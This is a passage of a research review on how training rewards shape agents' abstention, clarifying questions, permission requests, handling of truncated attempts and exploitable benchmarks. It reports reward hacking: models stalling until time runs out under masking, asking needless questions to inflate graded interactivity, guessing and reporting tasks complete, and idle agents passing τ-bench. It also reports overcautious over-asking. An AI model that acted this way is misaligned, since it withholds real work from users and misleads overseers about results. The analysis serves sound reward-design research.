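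Unlike the penalty for wrong answers, this reward encourages the model to guess on answerable questions even when it has no idea, because "I don't know" scores lower than a wrong answer. The method can teach a model to notice missing information, but not to admit that it lacks knowledge.

The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked examples and then applied these rewards, with about 30% unanswerable questions in the mixture. On their test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% for the original model to 68.1%, and the model correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. They also varied the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions:

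| Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of answerable questions. The penalty reduced this to about a fifth, which is still substantial. Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, and accuracy was higher than the original model's 48.8%. But the model trained without unanswerable questions was about ten points more accurate and almost never abstained on answerable ones.

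### Abstaining only at deployment

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to abstain from training altogether. Their model answers every question and also reports its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a forecast. After training, the developer shows users only the answers whose confidence is above λ / (1 + λ).

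A model gets its best average Brier score by honestly reporting how likely it is to be right. If it is right 70% of the time, its average squared error is 0.21 when it reports 0.7, 0.25 when it reports 0.5, and 0.30 when it reports 1.

But the Brier score alone could encourage the model to give wrong answers. A model that is right 20% of the time and reports 0.2 has an average Brier score of 0.16. It could reduce this to zero by always giving a wrong answer and reporting 0. The 2 points for each correct answer prevent this, because the model would lose 0.4 points on average to save 0.16.

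Training like this can't reward silence, and every attempt shows whether the model was right. It also keeps pushing the model strongly towards accurate confidence reports when confidence is low, whereas the push towards answering weakens when answers are rare. That advantage depends on scoring the whole range of confidence reports. When the researchers gave every confidence level below the threshold the same score, part of the problem returned.

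In simulations with a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. Models that learned to choose abstention answered none, while models that learned to report confidence answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

The results with language models were less conclusive. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, while the Brier error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Abstaining at deployment clearly avoided the collapse. But a model that is right 69% of the time would have an error of about 0.21 if it reported a confidence of 0.69 for every question. If these figures cover the same questions, the confidence reports were therefore not very informative. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run, and its error of 0.05 is again close to what a constant report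 would achieve.

The researchers computed the confidence values by applying a simple formula to the model's internal state, and they name this step as the main limitation. They did not test confidence that the model states in words. Stated confidence might work less well, since Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that it tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

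*Knowing When to Quit* also leaves the decision to abstain until deployment, but has the system decide while the model is still generating its answer. A small added network reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a chosen value, the system stops the generation. Training this network doesn't change the language model, so it can't make the model less capable.

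The researchers tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems that a Qwen2.5 model solved 43% of the time. When the system abstained on 90% of problems, 91% of its answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. But it gave only about 9 correct answers per 100 problems, instead of the 43 expected if it answered them all. A strict threshold at deployment can also make a system answer very few questions, although the developer can lower the threshold without retraining the model.

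## Asking questions instead of acting

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can also ask. The answer may save it from a mistake, but the question takes the user's time and delays the point at which the agent can fail. An agent can therefore learn to ask too much or, just as easily, too little.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent earns +1 for doing what the user wanted and −1 for anything else. If it has a 60% chance of guessing right, acting at once earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the answer to a question would raise that chance to 95%, acting afterwards earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The answer raises the average reward by 0.7, so the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

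M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use the general form of this rule:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

A question is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. One example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The agent could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table probably matters more.

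The value of asking also depends on whether the user knows the answer and on the agent's other options. If the user can answer only half the time, the question in the first example is worth 0.35. An agent with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 on average by acting. If it can decline for a score of 0, declining is its best action without the user's answer, and an answer that raises its chance of being right to 95% is worth 0.9.

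### When questions cost the agent nothing

Suppose an agent receives 100 requests. Twenty are vague, with the same odds as in the first example. The other 80 are clear, and the agent gets them right 94% of the time without asking and 95% of the time after asking.

| Policy | Total if questions are free | Total if each question costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Ask only about vague requests | 88.4 | 86.4 |
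| Always ask | 90 | 80 |

If training doesn't penalize asking, the best policy is to ask about everything, even though 80 of the 100 questions gain almost nothing.

Simulated users can also hide the drawbacks of asking questions. People can't take part in thousands of practice conversations, so developers usually have a second language model play the user. This model replies at once and often has a complete description of the task. A real user may take an hour to reply, but a reward that ignores waiting gives the agent the same score either way.

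M R and colleagues tested whether training with less patient simulated users would help. They removed one to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small model for the share of missing details it recovered by asking. One copy of the model trained with users who answered everything, and another with users who could stop answering at any point. Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit. When both copies faced impatient users, the copy trained with patient users recovered 69.1% of the details and the other recovered 65.9%.

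### Questions that only look useful

Some rewards encourage models to appear careful. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for succeeding at the task and for how interactive another language model rated the conversation, and penalized long conversations. On document editing, the interactivity score rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, while a measure of similarity to the target document rose only from 32.2 to 36.8.

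On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Every version of the reward that looked ahead to later turns included the interactivity score, so the experiments don't show how much that score contributed to the needless questions.

In a study with 201 participants, those who used the trained model still spent 10.4% less time on a piece of writing than those who used the original, although some complained that it asked for information they had already given. The published figures imply that people using the original model took about 6% longer when it was simply instructed to ask questions than when it had no such instruction.

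In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to question users about incomplete bug reports before a separate coding agent started work. Running the coding agent after every practice attempt would have taken too much computing power, so a language model graded the questions directly. Such grades are easy to exploit. For example, the small model can ask for the exit code of a failed build when the report already gives it. The user can easily answer, but the coding agent learns nothing. The small model can also ask for version numbers on every report.

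The researchers therefore rewarded questions that asked for new information, avoided stock wording, stayed within what the user could know and targeted the details that seemed to matter most for fixing the bug. A set of questions that failed an early check earned no reward for passing later checks. With the trained model's questions, the coding agent fixed the bugs in 36.8% of 250 incomplete reports, compared with 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports. GPT-5's questions led to a similar rate of 35.6%, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, compared with 3.0 for the trained model. When the researchers removed the check on what users could know, the success rate fell to 24.4%, only 2 percentage points higher than with no questions.

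Liang and colleagues guarded against the same problem when they rewarded a model for explaining what was missing from an unanswerable question. They chose a strict checker for training because a lenient one might reward explanations that only sounded right.

### Putting a price on questions

A more direct remedy for over-asking is to charge for each question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, used the reward

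accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer)

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. A question pays if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. The model receives α and β at the start of each conversation, so it can learn to ask freely when questions are cheap and to guess when they are expensive. It can also answer several interpretations at once, which avoids a question but takes more words.

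The researchers fine-tuned the model on its highest-scoring conversations. A lucky guess can score as well as a good question, so they first found which course of action scored best on average across all of a query's possible meanings.

On AmbigQA, a set of mostly ambiguous factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification 55% of the time when asking carried no penalty, 43% at a penalty of 2 and 18% at a penalty of 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties in its instructions but not trained on them, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50% of the time.

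Needless questions also made answers worse. When the researchers forced the untrained model to ask before answering, its accuracy on unambiguous questions fell from 35.6 to 31.9 on AmbigQA and from 71.5 to 68.9 on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 2 points on AmbigQA and about 10 on PACIFIC. The trained model still asked slightly too often. It asked for clarification on 26% of the unambiguous AmbigQA questions, compared with 20% for the best policy the researchers could identify in hindsight.

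A flat penalty for questions is the same whether the user can answer in a word or needs an afternoon of work. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead base the penalty on effort. The penalty is 0.1 for a question the user can't answer, 0.5 for one that would take extra work to answer, such as reading code, and zero for one about what the user already had in mind.

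The researchers tested the method on vague requests to find particular functions in a codebase, and measured the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session also failed this measure if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking anything. The share was 44% before training, 42% after training on task success alone and 76% with the full reward, which also covered the user's stated preferences. When they removed only the penalties for questions from the full reward, the share fell to 38%, which is good evidence that the penalties improved the agent's questions. Accuracy was almost as high with the full reward (56.3) as with task success alone (56.8).

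However, the penalties for burdensome questions have no effect on attempts that fail completely, because the training method raises any negative total reward to 0 before it compares attempts. Such attempts score 0 either way, so the agent has no reason to spare the user when it expects to fail.

Limiting the number of questions doesn't limit their length. M R and colleagues allowed their models a fixed number of questions, and training made the questions 22 to 37 words longer on average. In their study with 76 people, though, the trained model's users answered fewer questions and finished sooner.

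### Learning to ask at all

Models don't always ask too many questions when asking carries no penalty, because a model that never asks is never rewarded for asking. Training on example conversations often fails to get a model to start asking. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), such training lowered a Qwen 2.5 model's score on writing tasks from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.65. The model in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* never asked a question after training on about 1,300 example conversations.

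That paper then compares four rewards for reinforcement learning on PACIFIC. All of them reward correct answers.

| Added to the reward | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Credit for informative questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

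Without any additions to the reward, the model rarely asked questions, even though it wasn't penalized for properly formed ones. Informative questions earn credit based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. This credit improves the questions but has no effect on attempts in which the model doesn't ask any.

The timing bonus fills that gap. On an ambiguous query, asking earns 0.3 and answering directly loses 0.3. On a clear query, asking loses 0.3 and answering directly earns nothing. If a query has probability q of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) on average and answering directly earns −0.3q. The bonus therefore favours asking whenever q is above one third. If direct answers to clear queries also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half.

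This low threshold may explain some of the needless questions. About 16% of the dataset is ambiguous, so in every 100 queries the full method would ask a question on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would go to users whose queries were clear. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap between 8.7% and 87.3% is strong evidence that the reward determines how often this model asks.

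Other methods reward questions for both their timing and their content. *When and What to Ask* (2026) penalises final answers that come too early. *SpeakRL* (2025) found that training models to ask questions improved task success and shortened conversations, since a good question can save several rounds of correction.

A model can learn to ask good questions without learning when to stop. M R and colleagues had their models ask exactly as many questions in training as there were missing details, and recovery rose from 27.7% to 78.2% for the copy trained with patient users. When that copy could choose when to stop, it asked roughly two fewer questions and recovered less. The copy trained with impatient users stopped almost five questions short, even when the user was patient. Neither copy had chosen when to stop during training, so they did not learn to stop early from reward.

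### Agents that guess instead

Coding agents often ask too few questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) gave agents either full bug reports or summaries that left out important details. A simulated user with the full report could answer questions. One prompt allowed questions, while another told the agent that asking was critical to success. In the table, "missed" is the share of summaries on which the agent didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of full reports on which it did.

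| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, made DeepSeek ask less and had no effect on Qwen. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both became better at telling the two kinds of report apart, but Sonnet 3.5 also asked more needless questions, while Sonnet 4 asked fewer. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they may have missed later ones. When they required agents to ask, every model fixed more of the summarized bugs, by as much as 74%.

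More recent models still sometimes fail to ask. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on errands that involve simulated services such as email and calendars. In 100 of the tasks, the agent needs information that only the user has, such as a preferred time for dinner, and it is instructed to ask for anything the services don't contain. In 29.5% of attempts at these tasks, the agent finished without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts with a reply, and the successes usually came from a default choice that happened to be right. Agents that guessed still did better than an agent that ended at once, which solved none of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48%.

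Some of the agents might have asked a question that the simulated user failed to answer. To check, the researchers used AI to help review 100 randomly chosen attempts in which the agent had received no reply. In 99, the agent had made no substantive request, and in the other it had asked only about optional edits. Because the sample excluded attempts that received a reply, the 99% figure does not apply to agents in general.

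The 29.5% figure probably overstates how often these agents fail to ask in everyday use. The task writers designed the tasks so that consulting the user was the hard part, and kept only those that a reference model had failed. On the other hand, a reply doesn't prove that the agent asked the right question. Claude Fable 5 requested the missing information in 22 of the 30 opening messages that the researchers examined. In some of the others, it had guessed and reported that the task was complete.

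Wu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that models ask too few questions because common training methods score one reply at a time. A clarifying question contains no solution, so it can score lower than an answer full of assumptions. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words but doesn't specify the details. Code with several unrequested steps scored higher than a question when only the immediate reply was rated for helpfulness, but asking scored much higher when the reward was based on a simulation of the next few turns.

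Experiments that change only the reward show that training can make a model ask too much or too little. For the released models in *Ambig-SWE* and *MultiVerse*, training is only a suspected cause, because neither study compares the same model before and after a stage of its training. Qwen doesn't ask questions under any prompt, which suggests a fixed habit, and training on fully specified tasks with no user present would not have taught an agent to ask.

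### Stopping for permission

An agent may ask for permission even when the task is clear, because asking can prevent an action that the user would have refused. If the user would refuse with probability p, and acting without asking would in that case cause damage D, asking is worthwhile when p × D is greater than the harm done by interrupting the user.

Suppose the chance of refusal is 2% and an interruption does 0.1 units of harm. Asking permission before sending an email that could do 50 units of damage prevents 1 unit of expected damage, so the agent should ask. Asking before renaming a file, where a mistake would do 0.5 units of damage, prevents only 0.01, so the agent should proceed without asking.

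Interruptions add up during a long task because the agent may make no progress until the user notices. Ten requests that each wait 15 minutes delay the task by two and a half hours. In training with a simulated user who approves everything immediately, the same requests would take almost no time, and the agent would lose nothing by stopping at every step unless the reward penalized it. Sun and colleagues give some simulated users a preference for questions only at the start or for no questions, so an agent that stops halfway through to ask can lose reward with those users.

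Developers also use the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions, to discourage stopping. Yang and colleagues quote OpenClaw's instructions to "continue until done or genuinely blocked" and "come back with answers, not questions". Hermes's instructions tell the agent not to stop after a plan or a single command. But OpenClaw's instructions also require the agent to ask before sending emails or public posts, and OpenHands's instructions require confirmation before changes that could break existing behaviour.

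A harness can change how often the same model asks questions. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls under OpenClaw looking for information that only the user had. Under a minimal harness, it asked the user and got the answer. In all three runs, Claude Fable 5 also finished more attempts without a reply under OpenClaw than under the minimal harness. Training can't explain these differences, because each model was the same under both harnesses. OpenClaw's instructions to keep going are a likely cause, but OpenClaw also presents its tools differently, and the experiments don't separate the two.

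Some agents receive contradictory instructions about asking for permission. Many MultiVerse tasks include an instruction never to ask for confirmation, while OpenHands includes one to confirm any new plan after a major problem. An agent that stops for permission under both instructions may be doing so because of its prompt, not because it learned to stall.

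## How training scores an attempt that runs out of time

A coding agent that keeps testing its own work may still be busy when it reaches its limit on steps or tokens. Its developers can count the unfinished attempt as a failure, estimate the reward it would have received with more time, or mask it, which means leaving it out of the training update. Masking seems fair when the attempt was on its way to a right answer, but it also lets a model avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by never giving one.

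### Estimating what the attempt would have earned

The case for estimating dates from before language models, when researchers mostly trained agents on games and simulated robots. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the right treatment depends on whether the deadline belongs to the task. If it does, the agent should be able to see how much time is left, and it earns nothing after the deadline. If the limit exists only to make training more convenient, the last step before it should count as

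r + γ · v(s′)

r is the reward for the last step, s′ is the situation in which the agent ran out of time, and v(s′) is the agent's current estimate of the return from there. Suppose the warehouse robot runs out of time two squares from the door and estimates the value of the square it is on at 0.9. Its last step then counts as about 0.89 instead of 0.

The researchers compared these treatments on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, staying put carried none, and every episode ended after three steps. An agent that could not see the time left always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that could see it went for the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stayed put, which was the best policy under that deadline. The agent that used the estimate headed for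 the most rewarding goal, which is the right choice if the deadline is only a convenience, and staying put would then be a mistake.

Estimation also worked on a simulated one-legged robot, which could hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of 200. But an estimate that is too high gives an idle agent credit for a success it will never reach. Without discounting or a step penalty, this error can sustain itself, as in the two-state loop that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis describe.

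GRPO and RLOO compare attempts with one another instead of predicting returns, so they don't produce these estimates. Developers who train language models with them usually count an unfinished attempt as a failure or exclude it from the loss.

### Counting it as a failure

If an unfinished answer scores 0, a model can raise its score by finishing sooner as well as by answering better. In *PAEC* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason, about a tenth of responses exceeded the 3,072-token limit at the start of training. That share fell as the model adapted to the limit.

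He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, separate the two routes to a higher score:

training accuracy = chance of finishing × accuracy when finished

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, for a training accuracy of 42%. If it learns to finish 90% of them but gets only 65% of those right, its training accuracy rises to 58.5%.

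Something similar happened when the team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40% of its responses hit the limit before finishing. Over the next 100 steps, that share dropped sharply and training accuracy rose. Accuracy on finished responses fell over the same steps, then began to recover. It may have fallen because attempts at harder problems, which used to hit the limit, started to finish and their errors were then counted, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model was reasoning worse.

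Penalizing an agent for running out of turns can make it run out more often. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faults in the code of scientific simulations, with a limit of 50 turns. In a run that counted unfinished attempts as failures, the average reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 and then collapsed to 0.078. The model had gone from writing 1,125 tokens per turn to 327. According to the researchers, the shorter turns caused more attempts to reach the limit, and each new failure strengthened the pressure to write less.

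### What masking rewards

Masking takes away the penalty for running out, but developers can do this in two ways. They can still include the unfinished attempt's score of 0 in the group average, or they can leave it out of the average too. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are right, three are wrong and three run out of time. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the advantages are:

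| Outcome | Counted as failures | Masked, but kept in the average | Masked and left out of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.60 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Out of time | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one attempt is going badly and has only a 10% chance of ending in a right answer. If unfinished attempts count as failures, finishing has an average advantage of −0.15 and running out of time has an advantage of −0.25, so training favours finishing. Under masking, running out of time has an advantage of 0, while finishing still averages −0.15 if the group average includes unfinished attempts and −0.30 if it doesn't. In both cases, training favours running out of time.

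More generally, finishing a masked problem has a positive expected advantage only when the attempt's chance of being right is above the group average, which is 25% in one version and 40% in the other. Running out of time works like answering "I don't know" when wrong answers are penalized, except that the model outputs no such admission and uses the maximum computing time. If every finished attempt is wrong, however, all the advantages are zero and masking creates no incentive to run out of time.

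Keeping unfinished attempts in the average limits the incentive to run out of time. As more attempts run out of time, the average falls, and training favours finishing at a lower chance of success. The five finished attempts in the example have a total advantage of +0.75, so training still favours finishing overall. If unfinished attempts are left out of the average, that total is 0. A model that finishes only the attempts most likely to succeed then raises the average, which gives it even less incentive to finish an attempt that might fail.

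### The Skywork comparison

He and colleagues tested all three rules, starting each run from the same 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8K tokens.

| Treatment of unfinished responses | Share that ran out | Training accuracy | Accuracy when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Masked, but kept in the average | In between | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
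| Masked and left out of the average | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

The last row matches the incentive in the worked example. The model did better on the responses it finished, but it finished fewer responses and solved fewer problems overall. The researchers think this looks like a form of reward hacking.

They then tested the models on AIME 2024 problems with a limit of 32K tokens, which few responses reach. All three did equally well. If the extra length under masking had reflected better reasoning, the masked models should have scored higher once they had room to finish. The result also shows that the masked models could still finish and answer correctly.

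But the experiment doesn't prove that the model was stalling on problems it would have failed. Responses could also have grown because nothing discouraged length any more, which would produce the same curves. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether responses hit the length limit mostly on attempts that were already going wrong. The researchers also point out that masking left fewer responses to learn from in each update, which may be why it brought no improvement at 32K.

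They chose not to use masking in their final training method. In its first stage, their mathematics model's average token use fell from 12.5K to 5.4K, with similar accuracy at the 32K limit.

### More masking, longer answers

Masking also lengthened the answers of coding models. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of unfinished answers that were masked. With more masking, answers grew faster and settled closer to the maximum length, though masking only 30% of the eligible answers produced about the same growth rate as masking all of them. Accuracy rose quickly under heavy masking and then declined, while under lighter masking it improved for longer and peaked higher.

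The team's solution was to mask an unfinished answer only if it passed some checks. One check compares the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them, and an answer that repeats itself is not masked. Training also masks only a random share of the answers that pass. The repetition check stops the simplest way of filling up the limit, but a model could still fill it with varied text.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method and a 4K-token limit solved 38.7% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, when allowed 8K tokens per answer. Models trained with two standard methods each solved 36.3%. The new method also changed how randomly the model sampled its answers, so selective masking may not account for the whole gain.

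The two teams reached different conclusions about whether a short limit does lasting harm. Li and colleagues found that a tight limit early in training left models with shorter, less varied answers even after the team relaxed it, and that beyond a certain point the models barely recovered. He and colleagues raised their limit from 8K to 16K after 540 steps, and within about 500 more steps their model caught up with one trained at 16K throughout. The teams used different models and tasks, and a limit probably does more harm the further it falls below the length that good solutions need.

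### Why developers mask anyway

A model can reason soundly and still run out of tokens just before the answer. Counting the attempt as a failure makes every token in it less likely, including the useful ones. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for training reasoning models, treats such penalties as noise because they can give a model the wrong signal about whether its reasoning was valid. When the team started with a basic version of GRPO and masked truncated attempts out of the loss, their 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36% and training became more stable.

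Agents have another reason to need masking. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) is a coding agent whose training masked every attempt that hit its limit on context length, steps or time. An agent can fix a bug by accident, fail to notice, and keep editing unrelated files until it runs out of steps. Without masking, that attempt would earn full reward if the tests still passed, which would reinforce the pointless edits. With masking, an attempt earns reward only if the agent deliberately submits its work. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

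Masking gives an agent a reason to stall when it is likely to fail, because running out of time lets it avoid a bad score. If the agent has already solved the task, carrying on until time runs out loses it the reward.

Geng and colleagues report the clearest benefit. When they repeated their training on the scientific code with unfinished attempts masked but kept in the average, the average reward rose from 0.487 to 0.914, and the length of each turn stayed about the same. The share of attempts that ran out of time fell from 39.5% in the first five steps to 6.6% in the last five. On 14 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857. On a second scientific program, an ocean model, the share of attempts that ran out of time fell from 34.1% to 23.8%.

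These results are evidence against the idea that masking always teaches a model to run to the limit. This version of masking still favours finishing on average, as the worked example shows. The comparison is imperfect because the masked run began with a higher reward than the unmasked one, and each condition had only one run. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for web research agents, whose attempts ran out of turns or tokens 10–15% of the time.

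### Collapses without stalling

Masking can also fail for reasons unrelated to stalling. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried DeepSWE's masking rule on their own coding agent, and the agent's reward fell until training collapsed. They suggest the rule suited DeepSWE because that agent started reinforcement learning without prior training on examples and practised on easier tasks. Their own agent had already learned from many long examples.

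Scoring unfinished attempts as 0 had not worked either. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting anything. When the researchers graded the code these attempts left behind, they found that 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug, so roughly one in 20 of all attempts had succeeded but scored 0.

These needless checks fit the definition of stalling, but they appeared at the start of reinforcement learning, when the scoring rule had had little time to produce them. Song and colleagues attribute them to the model's lack of confidence and to tests too strict for the agent to satisfy.

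Their solution was to submit the code automatically when time ran out:

| How the attempt ends | Bug fixed | Bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | 1 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent whose current code has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average by submitting it and 0.3 by letting time run out. Because an unfinished failure scores no better than a submitted one, the agent can't avoid a failing score by waiting. But it still has a reason to keep working if it can improve the code and submit in time. Training was stable under this rule. The agent could also see how many steps it had left, much like the agents that Pardo and colleagues gave a clock.

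*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case in which masking attempts that hit the token limit stopped a model from learning. Most attempts were long for good reasons and hit the limit, so masking discarded most of each batch. Too few attempts remained in each group to compare, and the reward went flat. The remedy was to raise the limit so that good attempts could finish. A flat reward can look like a model that has given up, and Verma advises developers to check how much of each batch a setting like this removes.

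### Charging for length

Developers can also make long answers gradually more expensive, so that the score doesn't change abruptly at the limit. *DAPO* adds the following penalty to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

| Length of the response, L | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| Between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens | (16,384 − L) / 4,096 |
| At the limit of 20,480 tokens | −1 |

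A response of 18,432 tokens has a penalty of −0.5, so it scores 0.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. A response that runs out of tokens without an answer scores −2, which is worse than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so there is no incentive to run to the limit. A slow right answer still scores higher than a quick wrong one, because a right answer never scores below 0. But reasoning for 18,432 tokens is better than answering before the penalty begins only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points.

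Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The team added its techniques one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order.

An agent may learn to give up if it is penalized from the first step, just as a penalty per step can make crashing score better than a long walk to the goal. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) warns of this problem in training coding agents, because an attempt that ends after two turns incurs almost no penalty and can outscore a genuine attempt that fails after a hundred. Its reward is 0 for an attempt that runs out of time, on the grounds that a further penalty would discourage exploration, and −1 only for runs that were never valid attempts.

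*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, penalizes idling, looping and reaching the limit only in attempts that fail. A slow attempt that succeeds keeps its full reward, apart from a separate penalty for repeated searches. This avoids discouraging useful persistence, but an agent that is going to fail can still reduce its penalty by quitting early.

Geng and colleagues turned off the length penalty after checking which attempts it affected. In one run it affected 142 attempts (28%), of which 119 had already failed. They argue that in this kind of work, an attempt's length reflects how hard the fault is to find and repair.

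### When longer attempts are better

Longer attempts are weak evidence of stalling because successful training can also produce them. Song and colleagues compared their coding agent before and after reinforcement learning on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The share it solved rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, and its attempts became longer. After training, they most often took between 120 and 140 turns, close to the limit of 150, and included many more test runs and edits.

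DeepSWE similarly took more steps per attempt as training went on but wrote less at each one. It learned to write about 2,000 tokens when working out the cause of a bug and only 100 to 200 for simple steps such as searching a file. Over 200 training steps, the share of problems it solved rose from 23% to 42%.

Some of the extra work may still have been avoidable. Song and colleagues later gave their agent better tools for navigating code and trained it further. It then solved 61.0% of the problems in an average of 91.7 turns, compared with 61.4% in 111.2 turns before. The extra turns were not necessarily idle, since an agent with poorer tools may need to search more to find the same bug. To identify stalling, a developer has to look at what the extra turns contribute, for example by grading the code at several points in an attempt and checking whether it improves.

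## Benchmarks that give credit for doing nothing

A benchmark can have the same faults as a training reward. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for a simulated airline or shop. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and updates a database. A program then compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left.

Some requests break the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should decline these, so the database should end unchanged. An agent that ignores the request also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

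Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks gave credit for doing nothing. On the airline tasks, an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

The GPT-4o agent must therefore have failed some tasks that the idle agent passed. Little else follows from its score. Out of every 100 airline tasks, 38 needed no change and 62 did. The agent's 35 passes could all have come from either group, so it could have made the right changes in anywhere from 0% to 56% of the tasks that needed them.

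Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, replayed a successful τ-bench conversation through the official scoring program, and it scored 1. When they corrupted one database entry or replaced a required answer with a wrong one, it scored 0. The program is good at detecting wrong results, but on these tasks doing nothing gives the right result, so a stricter comparison of databases would not help. The benchmark could also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer which rule applied.

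### When the test becomes a reward

Zhu and colleagues used a trivial agent that had learned nothing, so the 38% shows that an agent could exploit the score, not that any agent has learned to do so. But a developer who used the same test as a training reward could teach an agent to be idle.

Suppose an agent in training handles 60% of the no-change tasks correctly and 20% of the others. On the airline tasks, it averages 0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.352, compared with 0.38 for doing nothing. If training compares attempts at the same task, an idle attempt has an advantage of about +0.4 on a no-change task and −0.2 on any other. Its average advantage is

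0.38 × 0.4 − 0.62 × 0.2 = +0.028

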